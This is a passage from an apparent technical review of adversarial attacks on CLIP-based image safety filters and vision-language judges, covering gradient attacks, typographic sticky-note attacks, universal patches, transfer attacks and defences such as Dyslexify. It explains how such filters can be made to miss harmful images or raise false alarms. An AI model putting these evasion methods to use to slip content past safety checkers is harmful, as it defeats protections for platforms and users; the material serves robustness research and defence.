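|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | 1.000 | 0.603 | 0.047 | 0.000 | 0.413 |
| Q16 | 1.000 | 0.497 | 0.170 | 0.002 | 0.417 |
| MultiHeaded | 1.000 | 0.707 | 0.321 | 0.001 | 0.507 |
| LAION's NSFW detector | 0.999 | 0.603 | 0.423 | 0.001 | 0.507 |
| NudeNet | 1.000 | 0.105 | 0.092 | 0.000 | 0.299 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.995 | 0.621 | 0.163 | 0.472 | 0.563 |
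| LLaVA | 0.945 | 0.784 | 0.458 | 0.712 | 0.725 |

The Stable Diffusion checker made no errors under noise and got every image wrong under PGD. Even a single draw of 500 images without a survivor would make it unlikely that more than about 0.6% of similar images could withstand the attack. Its reported average of 0.413 is the mean of all four columns:

(1.000 + 0.603 + 0.047 + 0.000) / 4 = 0.413

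More than half of that total comes from the noise test, which involves no attacker and which almost any encoder should pass, according to the first-order argument. Without that test, the average is 0.217. But an informed attacker would use PGD, which worked on every image, so the checker's robust accuracy at this budget is zero. Someone who read only the original average might think the checker stops two attacks in five.

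The gap between FGSM and PGD also shows where the linear estimate fails for this filter. With the same budget, 60% of the images survived FGSM and none survived PGD. If the score were linear in the pixels and there were only one concept, PGD could not have done better than FGSM. The gradient must therefore change considerably even within 0.01 of the original image, or the corners between concepts must matter, or both. Either way, the estimate understated what an attacker could achieve by recalculating the gradient.

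### What the rankings measure

Qu and colleagues conclude from the averages that detectors built on large pre-trained models such as CLIP are more robust than NudeNet, a detector trained for this one task. The FGSM scores support this, with 0.105 for NudeNet and between 0.497 and 0.707 for the four CLIP-based detectors. The PGD scores do not, because all five detectors score between 0.000 and 0.002. An attacker has to take more than one step against the CLIP-based detectors, which adds a little computing time. Training a classifier on top of the CLIP embedding, as LAION did, helped somewhat against DeepFool but made no difference against PGD.

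A similar question arises with AI-generated images, on which most of the detectors looked weaker. The Stable Diffusion checker's robust accuracy under FGSM was 0.353, compared with 0.603 on real-world images. Qu and colleagues looked for the cause in four of the other classifiers and found that these were less confident about AI-generated images to begin with. The same small change also increased their loss, a measure of how wrong the model is, by more. Both findings fit the first-order argument, since the budget an attacker needs is roughly

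distance of the score from the threshold / (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

An attacker needs a smaller pixel change to evade the detector when the distance to its threshold is smaller or the gradient is steeper. Under projected gradient descent (PGD), the difference between AI-generated and other images disappears, because a pixel-change budget of 0.01 was already more than enough for both. The benchmark used only that budget. Tests with much smaller budgets could show whether AI-generated images are easier to disguise, and by how much.

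Each robust accuracy figure in the benchmark also combines two kinds of failure. The 500 images could include both harmful pictures that the attack hides and harmless ones that it gets blocked. This makes no difference for the Stable Diffusion checker under PGD, where a score of zero means that every attack succeeded. Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. If half the images in a sample are harmful and the robust accuracy is 0.603, the filter might catch every harmful image but pass only 20.6% of the harmless ones, or it might pass every harmless image but catch only 20.6% of the harmful ones. A platform worried about illegal uploads would prefer the first filter. The Stable Diffusion checker's decision rule suggests that false alarms are easier to cause than misses, but the published figures cannot confirm this.

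### Vision-language models as judges

LLaVA and InstructBLIP, two open models with about 7 billion parameters each, seem to do much better. Each model writes an answer when asked whether an image is safe, and a smaller language model then sorts the answer into "safe", "unsafe" or "uncertain". Under PGD, LLaVA kept a robust accuracy of 0.712 on real-world images, while no classifier exceeded 0.002.

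That figure overstates LLaVA's robustness, because DeepFool reduced robust accuracy to 0.458 with the same budget. PGD had 100 steps and no reason to stop early, so it should have done at least as well. The same happened with InstructBLIP, which scored 0.472 under PGD and 0.163 under DeepFool. PGD also barely improved on FGSM against LLaVA, lowering robust accuracy only from 0.784 to 0.712. By the rules set out earlier for judging attack strength, these results are signs that PGD's search got stuck.

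The attack's design may explain part of this. A classifier has two possible outputs, but a language model can phrase a verdict in countless ways, so Qu and colleagues chose a target answer, such as "unsafe", and searched for pixel changes that made the model more likely to produce it. This search was narrower than necessary, because many other answers would have led to the same final verdict. The models' verdicts were also somewhat unstable. Plain noise changed LLaVA's verdict on 5.5% of the real-world images, so a few of the attacks may have succeeded for reasons unrelated to the gradient.

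There is some doubt about the DeepFool results too. Franceschi and colleagues prove that, when every pixel value changes by the same amount, the smallest step to a flat boundary is the distance in score divided by the sum of the absolute gradients. The formula in Qu and colleagues' appendix divides by the largest single gradient instead. With 150,528 equal gradients, this would make each step 150,528 times too long, and the budget limit would then cut it back to 0.01. This may be only a misprint, but if the code follows the printed formula, the DeepFool column comes from a cruder attack that repeats full-sized steps, and that attack still did better than PGD against both models.

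A successful attack is a valid counterexample whatever it is called, so LLaVA's robust accuracy on these images is at most 0.458, and it could be much lower. The benchmark does not show whether the same images survived each attack. If 45.8% survived DeepFool, 71.2% survived PGD and 78.4% survived FGSM, the share that survived all three could be anything from 0% to 45.8%.

LLaVA reads images through a CLIP encoder, and the results from Xing and colleagues show how easily a pixel change of 1/255 can mislead CLIP. This does not prove that LLaVA would fail, since its language model receives many features from different parts of the picture instead of one final embedding, and the attacker has to influence a written answer instead of a cosine. Still, its reliance on such a fragile encoder is another reason to require strong evidence before calling it robust. The table has no robustness score for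 GPT-4V, so it does not show how GPT-4V would fare.

### The fine-tuned judge

Qu and colleagues also built a detector, PerspectiveVision, by fine-tuning LLaVA (training the existing model a little further) on 80% of their labelled images. They repeated the attacks on 500 correctly classified images from the remaining 20% and 500 from a separate set of AI-generated images.

| Test images | Noise | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Reported average |
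|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out UnsafeBench images | 0.986 | 0.960 | 0.926 | 0.936 | 0.952 |
| Separate AI-generated images | 0.966 | 0.912 | 0.886 | 0.884 | 0.912 |

These averages are less misleading than the Stable Diffusion checker's because the scores in every column are high. The share of held-out images that survived all four tests could still be anywhere from 80.8% to 92.6%. For the separate set, it could be anywhere from 64.8% to 88.4%.

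It is harder to explain why the fine-tuned model should be robust, since its training data contained no attacked images. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ordinary photographs from the TinyImageNet collection. Its accuracy on unaltered images from that collection rose from 57.64% to 77.06%, but its accuracy under PGD rose only from 0.19% to 2.19%, so learning the task better gave it almost no protection. The comparison is imperfect because they adjusted CLIP's image encoder, whereas PerspectiveVision is a much larger model that answers in words.

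Part of the improvement may be real. Before fine-tuning, LLaVA was often wrong about which images were unsafe, and many of its correct answers may have been close calls that a slight change could reverse. A model that has learned the categories should give firmer answers, which a weak attack is less likely to overturn. The better result under noise also supports this explanation. But firmer answers can also flatten the gradient, which gives an attack little guidance even if a better search could still find a successful change. Either effect would produce high scores against the attacks in the table, so the scores can't be used to distinguish them.

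Qu and colleagues used the same setup that had already performed poorly against the original LLaVA. They give results for only one budget and one limit on the number of steps, so we can't tell whether a longer search or a larger budget would have lowered the scores. An average of 0.952 is a good reason to attack PerspectiveVision more thoroughly before relying on it against an informed attacker.

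### Who could carry out these attacks

All the gradient attacks in the benchmark assume white-box access, which is realistic for the seven detectors because anyone can download them. Against a private filter, an attacker would have to rely on attacks transferring from other models, which generally makes success less likely. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks on small colour photographs. It classified 46% of attacked images correctly when the attacker had its parameters and 64% when the attacks came from other models. UnsafeBench has no transfer tests, so its zeros do not apply directly to a private filter.

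The attacker must also control the pixels that reach the filter. Someone who uploads a picture to a platform has that control, at least until the platform resizes or compresses it, but someone who uses an image generator on a company's servers does not, because the filter checks the picture before the user receives it. The PGD result is therefore most relevant to filters that screen uploads or clean training data. For a hosted generator, it shows that images that can fool the checker exist very close to ordinary ones, but the user would still have to get the generator to produce one.

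## Experiments with written words inside images

An attacker can mislead a CLIP encoder by placing written words in a picture, which shifts the encoding toward what the words name. This is called a typographic attack, and it doesn't require calculating gradients or altering every pixel. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI stuck a note with the handwritten word "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Because the words are in plain sight, the attacker doesn't have to keep the pixel changes within a perturbation budget. The attacker also needs to know almost nothing about the model.

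*Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) points out that newer image generators can write captions and signs into their pictures. This means that even users of a hosted generator, who can't edit the pixels before the filter checks them, could attack the filter with written words.

*Pixels still beat text* (Fort, 2021), which appeared two days after OpenAI published the result, compared handwritten labels with pixel changes. Fort pasted the handwritten name of the correct class onto each of the 10,000 test pictures in CIFAR-10, and CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. Pixel changes too small to notice could still make CLIP assign a labelled picture to any other class, typically after fewer than 100 gradient steps. These changes often failed when Fort confined them to the label, as the first-order argument predicts, because the sum then covers far fewer pixels. Fort demonstrates the pixel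 attacks with examples and gives no success rate. The examples suggest that the two weaknesses are separate, and that a filter that ignored written words would still be vulnerable to pixel attacks.

### Why CLIP's training rewards reading

Suppose one image in a training batch is a poster for a jazz festival and its caption includes the festival's name. Probably only one of the several thousand captions in the batch contains that name. An encoder that detects the letters can match the pair without recognising the saxophone on the poster, and training strengthens whatever produces the match.

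Captions of web images often repeat words visible in the image. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran text-recognition software on the nearly two billion images of LAION-2B, a web collection on which many CLIP models train. The software found text in 54.6% of the images. In about a third of all the images, at least one of the visible words also appeared in the caption.

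Lin and colleagues then painted over the text and recalculated each image's similarity to its caption with one of OpenAI's smaller CLIP models. The average fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting over areas of similar shape elsewhere in the images lowered it only to 0.326, so the words themselves accounted for about 0.03 of the similarity. That is about three times the extra margin of 0.01 that the Stable Diffusion checker applies to pictures of children. However, the checker uses a larger CLIP model and compares images with short phrases instead of captions.

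To find out whether the captions cause the habit, Lin and colleagues trained new CLIP models on selected parts of LAION-2B. Three of the models used 12 million images each. The one trained only on images containing text was the best at matching words, but it classified 12.9% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 31.4% for a model trained on a random selection and 37.0% for one trained on text-free images. In a smaller comparison, every training image contained text and only the captions differed. When the captions never repeated the visible text, accuracy was 13.2%, about the same as for a random selection at that smaller scale. When at least 30% of the caption's words appeared in the picture, accuracy dropped to 2.9%. The loss of accuracy therefore comes mainly from captions that repeat the text, and much less from the text itself.

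Training on text-free images weakens a model's tendency to match pictures of words to the words themselves. Lin and colleagues trained a model on 107 million such images and tested it on pictures of single words on plain backgrounds. The average similarity between picture and word was 0.163, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's model and 0.368 for a model trained on LAION-2B. The new model's ImageNet accuracy was lower, at 52.6% against 63.3% and 66.6%, but the other two had trained on roughly four and nineteen times as many images. The smaller training set probably explains much of the gap, since text-free images gave better accuracy when the training sets were the same size.

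### How much damage a sticky note does

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest set of real photographs for measuring typographic attacks. Nine people with different phones photographed objects in homes, shops and streets, each object next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. The 1,162 photographs cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words or short phrases. Each photograph has two copies, one with the writing painted over and one with the same word in a computer font. The scene is otherwise the same, so a difference in a model's answers must come from the writing.

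Westerhoff and colleagues calculated each picture's cosine similarity to the name of the object and to the word on the note, and took whichever scored higher as the model's answer. Guessing would be right half the time. Across 99 models, the handwritten word lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, and the typed word by 36. The researchers also gave 12 vision-language models the same choice as a written question.

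| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word | Typed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.1% | 40.1% | 26.6% |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14, trained on LAION-2B | 99.4% | 70.9% | 58.9% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the encoder in the Stable Diffusion checker, matched 60% of the photographs to the handwritten word instead of the object, which is worse than guessing. Other encoders did much better, so the choice of encoder matters a great deal. Larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones. The attack caused more errors when the handwritten note was larger.

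Training data made a big difference. Ten models with the same design, ViT-B/16, scored between 68% and 92% on the handwritten notes. One trained on an unfiltered web collection scored 88.7%. Another, trained only on the part of that collection where OpenAI's ViT-L/14 found a high similarity between image and caption, scored 71.2%. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that selecting data this way passes the weakness on to the new model. Work by Lin and colleagues suggests how this happens, since images whose captions repeat the text in them tend to get high similarities and so are selected.

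The results of the two studies differ, but so do their measurements. Lin and colleagues found that the model trained on LAION-2B matched words on a plain background more strongly than OpenAI's did. In SCAM, where the words were on sticky notes beside real objects, OpenAI's models were the easiest to fool. A model that recognises objects confidently can still identify the object correctly, even if it reads the note well.

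The average loss of 26 points on SCAM probably understates what an adaptive attacker could achieve. Each photograph has only one word, chosen without any model in mind. An attacker could try several words and keep whichever worked.

### From two labels to a fixed threshold

SCAM tests which of two labels fits a picture better, whereas a similarity filter applies a fixed threshold. In SCAM, a written word can change the result by raising the picture's similarity to the word's label, even if the similarity to the object's label stays the same. The same effect could push a harmless picture with a harmful word over a filter's threshold, but a harmful picture gets through only if its similarity to the harmful label falls below the threshold. The results are therefore more informative about false alarms than about missed harmful pictures.

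A rough calculation shows the difference. Scale the image's embedding to length 1 and suppose that adding a word to the picture shifts it by a vector of length t. A harmless image has a similarity of 0.15 to a concept whose threshold is 0.20. If the shift points along the concept vector, t = 0.052 is enough to set off the filter. Now take a harmful image with a similarity of 0.25 and an unrelated word, whose shift is at right angles to both the embedding and the concept vector. The similarity becomes

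0.25 / √(1 + t²)

and reaches 0.20 only when t = 0.75, a shift about 14 times as large. Real words do not produce such tidy shifts, and one that also pointed away from the concept vector could be shorter. The calculation still suggests that typographic false alarms are much easier to cause than typographic misses.

Pictures containing only a word on a plain background had an average similarity of 0.317 to that word in OpenAI's smaller model, well above the Stable Diffusion checker's highest threshold of 0.22. If the larger encoder behaves similarly, a harmless sign that names a blocked concept could trigger the checker.

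*Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) tested a rule of this kind in a simulated household robot. The robot had an ordinary object detector, but CLIP overrode it whenever an object's cosine similarity to the requested item was above a fixed threshold. Printed labels elsewhere in the room misled the robot in 67.8% of 59 trials, and in some it picked up and delivered the wrong object. Iranmanesh and Liu selected these 59 from 1,199 trials, keeping only those in which they could clearly trace a failure to the label, because the robot often failed for other reasons. The percentage is therefore not a general failure rate for robots, but the experiment confirms that a written word can push a similarity over a fixed threshold.

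All of these measurements concern everyday objects. They show that the encoders inside similarity filters respond strongly to writing, but they do not measure how often written words cause a harm filter to make mistakes.

### Which parts of the encoder do the reading

Most CLIP image encoders divide a picture into small squares, called patches, and represent each patch by a vector. An extra vector, the summary vector, collects information about the whole picture as it passes through the layers of the network, and after the last layer it becomes the embedding. Components called attention heads supply this information. Each head gives every patch a weight and adds a weighted mix of the patches' content to the summary vector.

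Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, traced how written words get into the summary vector. They wrote wrong labels on photographs from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They then trained two simple classifiers on the summary vector after each layer, one to recover the object and one the written word. Accuracy on the object rose gradually across the layers. Accuracy on the word stayed low through the first half of the network and then jumped, passing 99% by the last layer in every model.

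The next step was to find the heads responsible. The researchers placed text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and calculated, for each head,

attention on patches with text / attention on all patches

added up over the photographs. In the smallest model, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all of them in the second half of the network. An intervention then tested whether these heads cause the errors. When Hufe and colleagues forced them to give less weight to the patches, typographic attacks became less effective, and when they forced more weight onto the patches, the attacks became more effective.

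The defence, also called Dyslexify, switches such heads off without retraining the encoder. It goes down the ranking and disables each head whose removal improves accuracy on labelled photographs, stopping before accuracy on ordinary photographs falls by one percentage point. It disabled 8 of 144 heads in the smallest model, and no more than about 10% in any model.

The model that gained most from Dyslexify on ImageNet-100 originally classified 83.24% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 46.70% of photographs with wrong labels written in them. The defence raised the second figure by 22.06 percentage points to 68.76%, recovering about 60% of the accuracy lost to the attack. It lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 0.66 points.

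Hufe and colleagues did not test their defense against an adaptive attacker. They accept that such tests are standard practice but call one "not feasible" here, because typographic attacks offer no gradient to follow. This is a weak reason, since a tester can search without gradients by trying many words, sizes and positions on each image and counting the defense as successful only if every attempt fails. The researchers also warn that someone could design inputs that draw more attention from the reading heads, which would be an adaptive attack.

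### Finding the reading heads without labelled images

Dyslexify needs photographs with known classes to decide which heads to disable. Two methods from 2026 avoid this. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, published the first in July. It adds words at known positions to 1,280 unlabelled images and probes each head with many random directions in the space of the head's output. For one direction, let aⱼ be the head's attention to patch j, vⱼ the strength of the direction in that patch, and m the attention-weighted average strength over all patches. The patch's contribution is

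aⱼ (vⱼ − m)

which is large if the head attends to the patch and the patch carries more of the direction than average. The method compares the positive contributions of patches with text to those of the other patches, averages over all the random directions, and by default selects heads at least one standard deviation above the average for their layer. No single direction has to mean anything, because a head that mostly carries text will favour the text patches for many of them. The search trains nothing and takes under a minute per model on one data-centre graphics card.

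The second method, from November, is described in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026). It does not train the encoder, but it does train a separate dictionary that breaks each head's output into many simple features. For each feature, the researchers collect the images that activate it most strongly and calculate how similar those images are to one another, which gives a "clarity score". A feature for Siamese cats scores high because its images look alike, while a feature for lettering scores low because it responds to book covers, shop signs and watermarks, which have little in common except text. Calculating the score requires no class labels or added words. The researchers also tested a gate that switches off a reading head only when its output is unusually strong compared with its output on text-free images.

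The table gives average accuracy over five CLIP models. Defense-Prefix (Azuma and Matsui, 2023) trains an extra piece of input placed before each class name in the text encoder. RTA-100 contains 1,000 typographic attacks. The next column uses ImageNet-100 photographs to which an image editor added neon signs, billboards and other lettering.

| Defence | RTA-100 | Photographs with added text | Ordinary photographs |
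|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 57.7% | 81.5% |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6% | 70.1% | 81.4% |
| Dyslexify, as re-run in November | 66.1% | 71.4% | 81.3% |
| Random directions (July) | 71.7% | 77.0% | 81.0% |
| Clarity score (November) | 69.9% | 75.3% | 80.5% |
| Clarity score with gate (November) | 67.7% | 74.8% | 81.4% |

The July method does slightly better under attack than the more elaborate November one. The gate's advantage is that it barely lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs. The choice of heads matters, since disabling equally large random sets changed accuracy on attacked photographs by between −5.1 and +7.9 points on average, depending on the model. But the best accuracy on the added text is still about four points below accuracy on ordinary photographs, and more than a quarter of the answers on RTA-100 are still wrong.

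Neither method has been shown to withstand an adaptive attack. The July results come from fixed collections of attacked images. In November, Liu and colleagues described their method as "a static defense against a static attack family" and expected that lettering far from ordinary print might get around it. The heads they select respond to scrambled letters much as they do to real words, which is some evidence that changing the wording alone would not help an attacker.

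These defences also do little for vision-language models, which use the patch vectors directly instead of one summary vector. When Liu and colleagues applied the July method to seven such models, accuracy on questions about attacked images rose by 0.01 to 1.73 percentage points.

### Harmful text that the Stable Diffusion checker misses

In *Is Safety Checker Still Safe?* (British Machine Vision Conference, 2025), Li, Chen and colleagues tested the Stable Diffusion safety checker directly. They produced images in which ordinary objects subtly form offensive text, and these got past it.

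With the labelled apple, the encoder gives too much weight to a plainly visible word, whereas here the filter gives too little weight to words that a person can make out. The encoder may not detect letters disguised as objects, or it may detect them but the checker may find no match for them, because its 17 concepts cover only nudity and sex. An insult on an ordinary printed sign could get past the filter for the second reason alone. Adding a concept vector for insults might fix that, but it would not help with text that the encoder doesn't detect.

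The researchers propose a detector, the Enhanced Safety Checker, that processes the image to expose the hidden text and then checks it. It needs no training, and they report that it detects both the hidden text and everything the original checker can detect. They designed it to counter one way of hiding text, and its success shows that this way can be countered. An attacker who knew about the processing step could look for text that stays hidden after it, so the detector needs to be tested against such an attacker before anyone relies on it for security.

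### Should a harm filter read?

Typographic attacks are a reason to make a filter ignore text, and offensive writing is a reason to make it read more carefully. The conflict shows in four kinds of picture:

| Picture | Correct decision | Filter that responds to text | Filter that ignores text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless scene with a sign naming a blocked concept | Pass | May block it | Passes it |
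| Harmful scene with a harmless label | Block | May miss it | Blocks it if it recognises the scene |
| Harmless scene with a hateful slogan | Block | May block it | Misses it |
| Hateful meme whose picture and caption are each harmless alone | Block | May miss it | Misses it |

Ignoring text helps with the first two rows but guarantees failure on the last two. That trade-off might be acceptable for a filter that only has to find nudity, since whether a picture shows a naked person rarely depends on the writing in it, but not for a hate speech filter, since the writing is often what makes a picture hateful.

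Hufe and colleagues found a large loss of reading ability when they gave their models pictures of words and a short list of possible answers. Dyslexify reduced the ViT-L model's accuracy from about 66% to 36%, and the loss ranged from about 9 to 31 percentage points across all models and list lengths. They advise against using the altered encoders where a system needs to recognise text. Liu and colleagues did not measure this loss in November, so the small losses on ordinary photographs in the earlier table don't show how well their method would preserve a filter's ability to judge a slogan.

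Changing the training data leads to the same conflict. Lin and colleagues trained BLIP, another model that links images and text, on three million images with and without visible text. In a test of finding the picture that matched a caption, leaving images with text out of training raised the success rate slightly on ordinary photographs, from 48.9% to 50.0%, but lowered it from 56.3% to 31.8% on pictures whose captions depended on visible writing.

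A platform also cannot reject every image containing text without blocking menus, maps, news graphics and most memes along with the attacks. Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025) note in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* that text is important in many uses of images.

### Adding a separate text reader

A developer can instead process the words and the picture separately. Text-recognition software finds the words and passes them to a text classifier, while a similarity filter checks the picture with the words blurred out. The system still has to interpret the words, but it no longer relies on the similarity filter to do so.

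Hufe and colleagues tested the blurring half of this design as a comparison for Dyslexify. Blurring gave higher accuracy in all five models on the ImageNet-100 photographs with wrong labels. In the model where Dyslexify had its largest gain, blurring reached 79.56%, compared with Dyslexify's 68.76%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the original. But the blurring software has to process every image, whereas Dyslexify changes the encoder once and adds no work afterwards.

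That test used text in three common fonts, which the software can easily find. An adaptive attacker would look for writing that the software misses but the encoder still picks up. Li and colleagues report in their poster that their hidden text easily fools text-recognition models too, so evading the software is possible. This does not show that such text would mislead a CLIP encoder about the rest of the picture, and a proper test would have to look for writing that does both. Blurring also removes whatever is behind the words. Running the similarity filter on the original picture as well would restore that information but bring back the false alarms from harmless signs.

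The hateful meme in the last row of the table is harder to catch, because its text and picture have to be judged together and splitting the work separates them. The text classifier receives a harmless sentence and the similarity filter receives a harmless picture, so both let the meme through. The text classifier may also have weaknesses of its own.

A large vision-language model can consider words and picture together, and the SCAM results suggest that it can read text in an image well without being misled by it. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by less than three percentage points when the handwritten notes were added. LLaVA's accuracy on images with notes rose from 58% with a 7-billion-parameter language model to 85% with a 34-billion-parameter one. Larger models were not always more accurate, however, and a 90-billion-parameter Llama model was among the exceptions, at 71%. A large vision-language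 model could replace the similarity filter or check the images the filter is unsure about, but it would cost much more per image. SCAM also tested only a choice between two everyday labels, with one fixed note per photograph. It did not test whether models can judge memes or withstand the harder attack of someone who rewrites the note after seeing the model's answer.

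## Experiments with patches and perturbations that work on any image

The gradient attacks in UnsafeBench calculate a new change for every image, while other attacks produce a single change that works on almost any image. One skilled person can make this change, and anyone who can paste one picture onto another can then use it without the encoder. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2024) made one for CLIP in about 18 hours on one consumer graphics card (*Sample-agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Vision-Language Pre-training Models*). Spread over 10,000 images, that is about six and a half seconds per image.

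### Universal perturbations and adversarial patches

A universal perturbation is one fixed change that misleads a model on most inputs. Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced the idea in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2017). The attacker adds the same small pixel changes δ to every image x. If k(x) is the model's label for x, the success rate is the share of images for which

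k(x + δ) ≠ k(x)

The first-order argument implies that one δ can lower the scores of many images only if their gradients largely agree. A shared δ also needs a larger perturbation budget. Xing and colleagues needed a budget of only 1/255 when they computed a separate δ for each image, whereas the universal perturbations below mostly use 12/255 to 32/255 and still fail on some images.

An adversarial patch is a visible, optimised pattern that covers a small part of an image or scene. The attacker limits its area and lets its pixels take any value. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, defined the best patch p for a target label y as the one that maximises

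mean over x, l and t of log Pr( y | A(p, x, l, t) )

Here A(p, x, l, t) is the result of applying a transformation t, such as rotation or resizing, to the patch p and placing it on image x at location l. Averaging over images makes the patch independent of the background, and averaging over locations and transformations makes it work even when someone places it carelessly or photographs it from a slight angle.

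Brown and colleagues photographed a banana on a table, and the network VGG16 labelled the photo "banana" with 97% confidence. When they added the printed patch to the table, VGG16 labelled the new photo "toaster" with 99% confidence. Pasting an ordinary picture of a toaster into test images was much less likely to produce the "toaster" label, so the effect does not come simply from showing the network a toaster.

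Their explanation is that classifiers learn to give one label to pictures containing several objects, so they learn to find whichever object stands out most, and the patch stands out more than any real object. A CLIP image encoder also has to condense a whole scene into one embedding, so a small, intense pattern could plausibly shift that embedding whatever else the picture contains.

### Patches made for CLIP

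Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AdvCLIP*, made the first reusable patch designed for CLIP. They assumed an attacker who has the public encoder but doesn't know what other people have built on it. Their method trains a patch to move each image's embedding away from its original position and from its caption's embedding, and to change which images lie close together. The patch covered 3% of the image, in the bottom right corner.

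Classifiers built on five CLIP encoders lost more than 55 percentage points of accuracy on average. Older methods reduced accuracy much less. In one image-text matching test on a ResNet50 CLIP encoder, AdvCLIP lowered the accuracy score by 67 points, compared with 30 for a patch made with the method of Brown and colleagues and 8 for the 2017 universal perturbation.

Zheng and colleagues used the same patch size, 38 by 38 pixels on a 224 by 224 image. They optimised the patch on 1,000 photographs with 5,000 captions, then pasted it onto every photograph in a separate test set. They tested searches that rank captions by similarity to an image and searches that rank images by similarity to a caption. The table gives the share of searches with a correct match among the top ten, for a patch designed only to push images away from their captions.

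| Encoder | Captions for an image, no patch | Captions for an image, patch | Images for a caption, no patch | Images for a caption, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 98.9% | 7.4% | 91.9% | 62.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | 98.3% | 4.8% | 90.0% | 45.6% |
| ViT-L/14 | 99.2% | 6.9% | 92.0% | 10.8% |

With a second patch, optimised against both kinds of search, every figure was 10.9% or lower. The patch also worked on images and tasks that weren't used to make it. On ImageNet, it lowered the zero-shot accuracy of ViT-L/14, the encoder in the Stable Diffusion checker, from 69.7% to 0.6%.

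### Why a ranking can survive when a threshold fails

The first patch ruined the search for captions on all three encoders, but on ViT-B/16 the search for images still worked nearly two-thirds of the time. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the patch moved all the images away from a given caption together, so their ranking hardly changed.

A little algebra shows how this could happen. Let f be an image's embedding, scaled to length 1, and suppose that the patch adds the same vector d to the embedding of every image. The similarity to a text embedding c, also of length 1, becomes

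(f · c + d · c) / ‖f + d‖

d · c is the same for every image. If the length ‖f + d‖ is also about the same for every image, all images' similarities to this text shift by about the same amount, so the images keep their order. But for a single image and two texts, d · c₁ and d · c₂ can differ greatly, which can change the order of the texts. This matches the results for ViT-B/16.

A similarity filter also compares many images with one text, but it uses a fixed number to decide. Suppose that a patch lowers every image's similarity to a blocked concept by 0.09, and that the threshold is 0.20. The similarities in this table are invented:

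| Image | No patch | Patch on every image | Patch on explicit images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit photograph A | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Explicit photograph B | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Beach scene | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Dog | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

Without the patch, the filter blocks both explicit photographs and passes the other two images. Adding the patch to every image doesn't change their order, so a search for the most explicit picture would still find photograph A. But the filter now passes all four images because none reaches 0.20.

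Lowering the threshold to 0.11 would catch the patched photographs, but the filter would then also block the unpatched beach scene and dog. Ranking uploads against one another wouldn't solve the problem either, because a real attacker would patch only the explicit images, as in the last column, and the beach scene would then rank first. The order stayed the same in the experiment partly because every image carried the same patch.

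Comparing two texts for the same image, as Q16 does, may be no safer against a patch, because this kind of comparison collapsed on all three encoders.

The evidence for a common shift is indirect, because Zheng and colleagues inferred it from the search results and reported no similarity scores. Their own patch supports it well on ViT-B/16 but poorly on ViT-L/14, where the success rate of the search for images fell to 10.8%. The AdvCLIP patch supports it better in their test on ViT-L/14, where the search for captions succeeded 19.2% of the time and the search for images 55.8%. How far the images keep their order therefore seems to depend on the patch as well as the encoder. A threshold can fail whether or not they keep it, because the attacker only needs the similarity to fall far enough.

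### Transfer to other encoders and tasks

Zheng and colleagues made each patch using the parameters of the encoder they attacked. A company with a private filter would want to know whether a patch or perturbation made on public encoders also works on its own encoder.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, made perturbations using groups of public CLIP encoders and tested them on nine others, including OpenAI's ViT-L/14. At each step, their method finds the encoders in the group that the perturbation misleads least and improves the perturbation against those. Each pixel value could change by at most 12/255 of its full range. They measured how much of its original accuracy each encoder lost, as a share averaged over eight image collections.

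| Reusable change | Encoders available when making it | Average share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| AdvCLIP patch | 1 | 3.1% |
| Whole-image perturbation | 1 | 48.4% |
| X-Transfer | 16 | 69.2% |
| X-Transfer | 32 | 73.6% |
| X-Transfer | 64 | 75.6% |

The AdvCLIP patch did great damage to the encoder it was built on but barely affected the others. Using many encoders made the attack much more effective, though most of the gain came from the first 16. With 64, encoders lost an average of 63.4% of their accuracy on ImageNet, which would reduce an accuracy of 70% to about 26%. The choice of training pictures mattered much less. Replacing ImageNet with another collection lowered the average loss for 16 encoders from 69.2% to 65.4%.

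The same precomputed perturbation also affected vision-language models that read images through a CLIP-type encoder, although Huang and colleagues had not designed it for any language model. In a captioning test, caption-quality scores fell by 64.1% for BLIP-2 and by 29.6% for LLaVA.

*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used a single public CLIP model to attack systems outside the CLIP family. The team made a perturbation that pulls any picture towards a chosen label and tested it on 85 image classifiers. On ImageNet, with a large perturbation limit of 32/255, classifiers gave an average of 69.7% of the altered pictures the chosen label, "hen".

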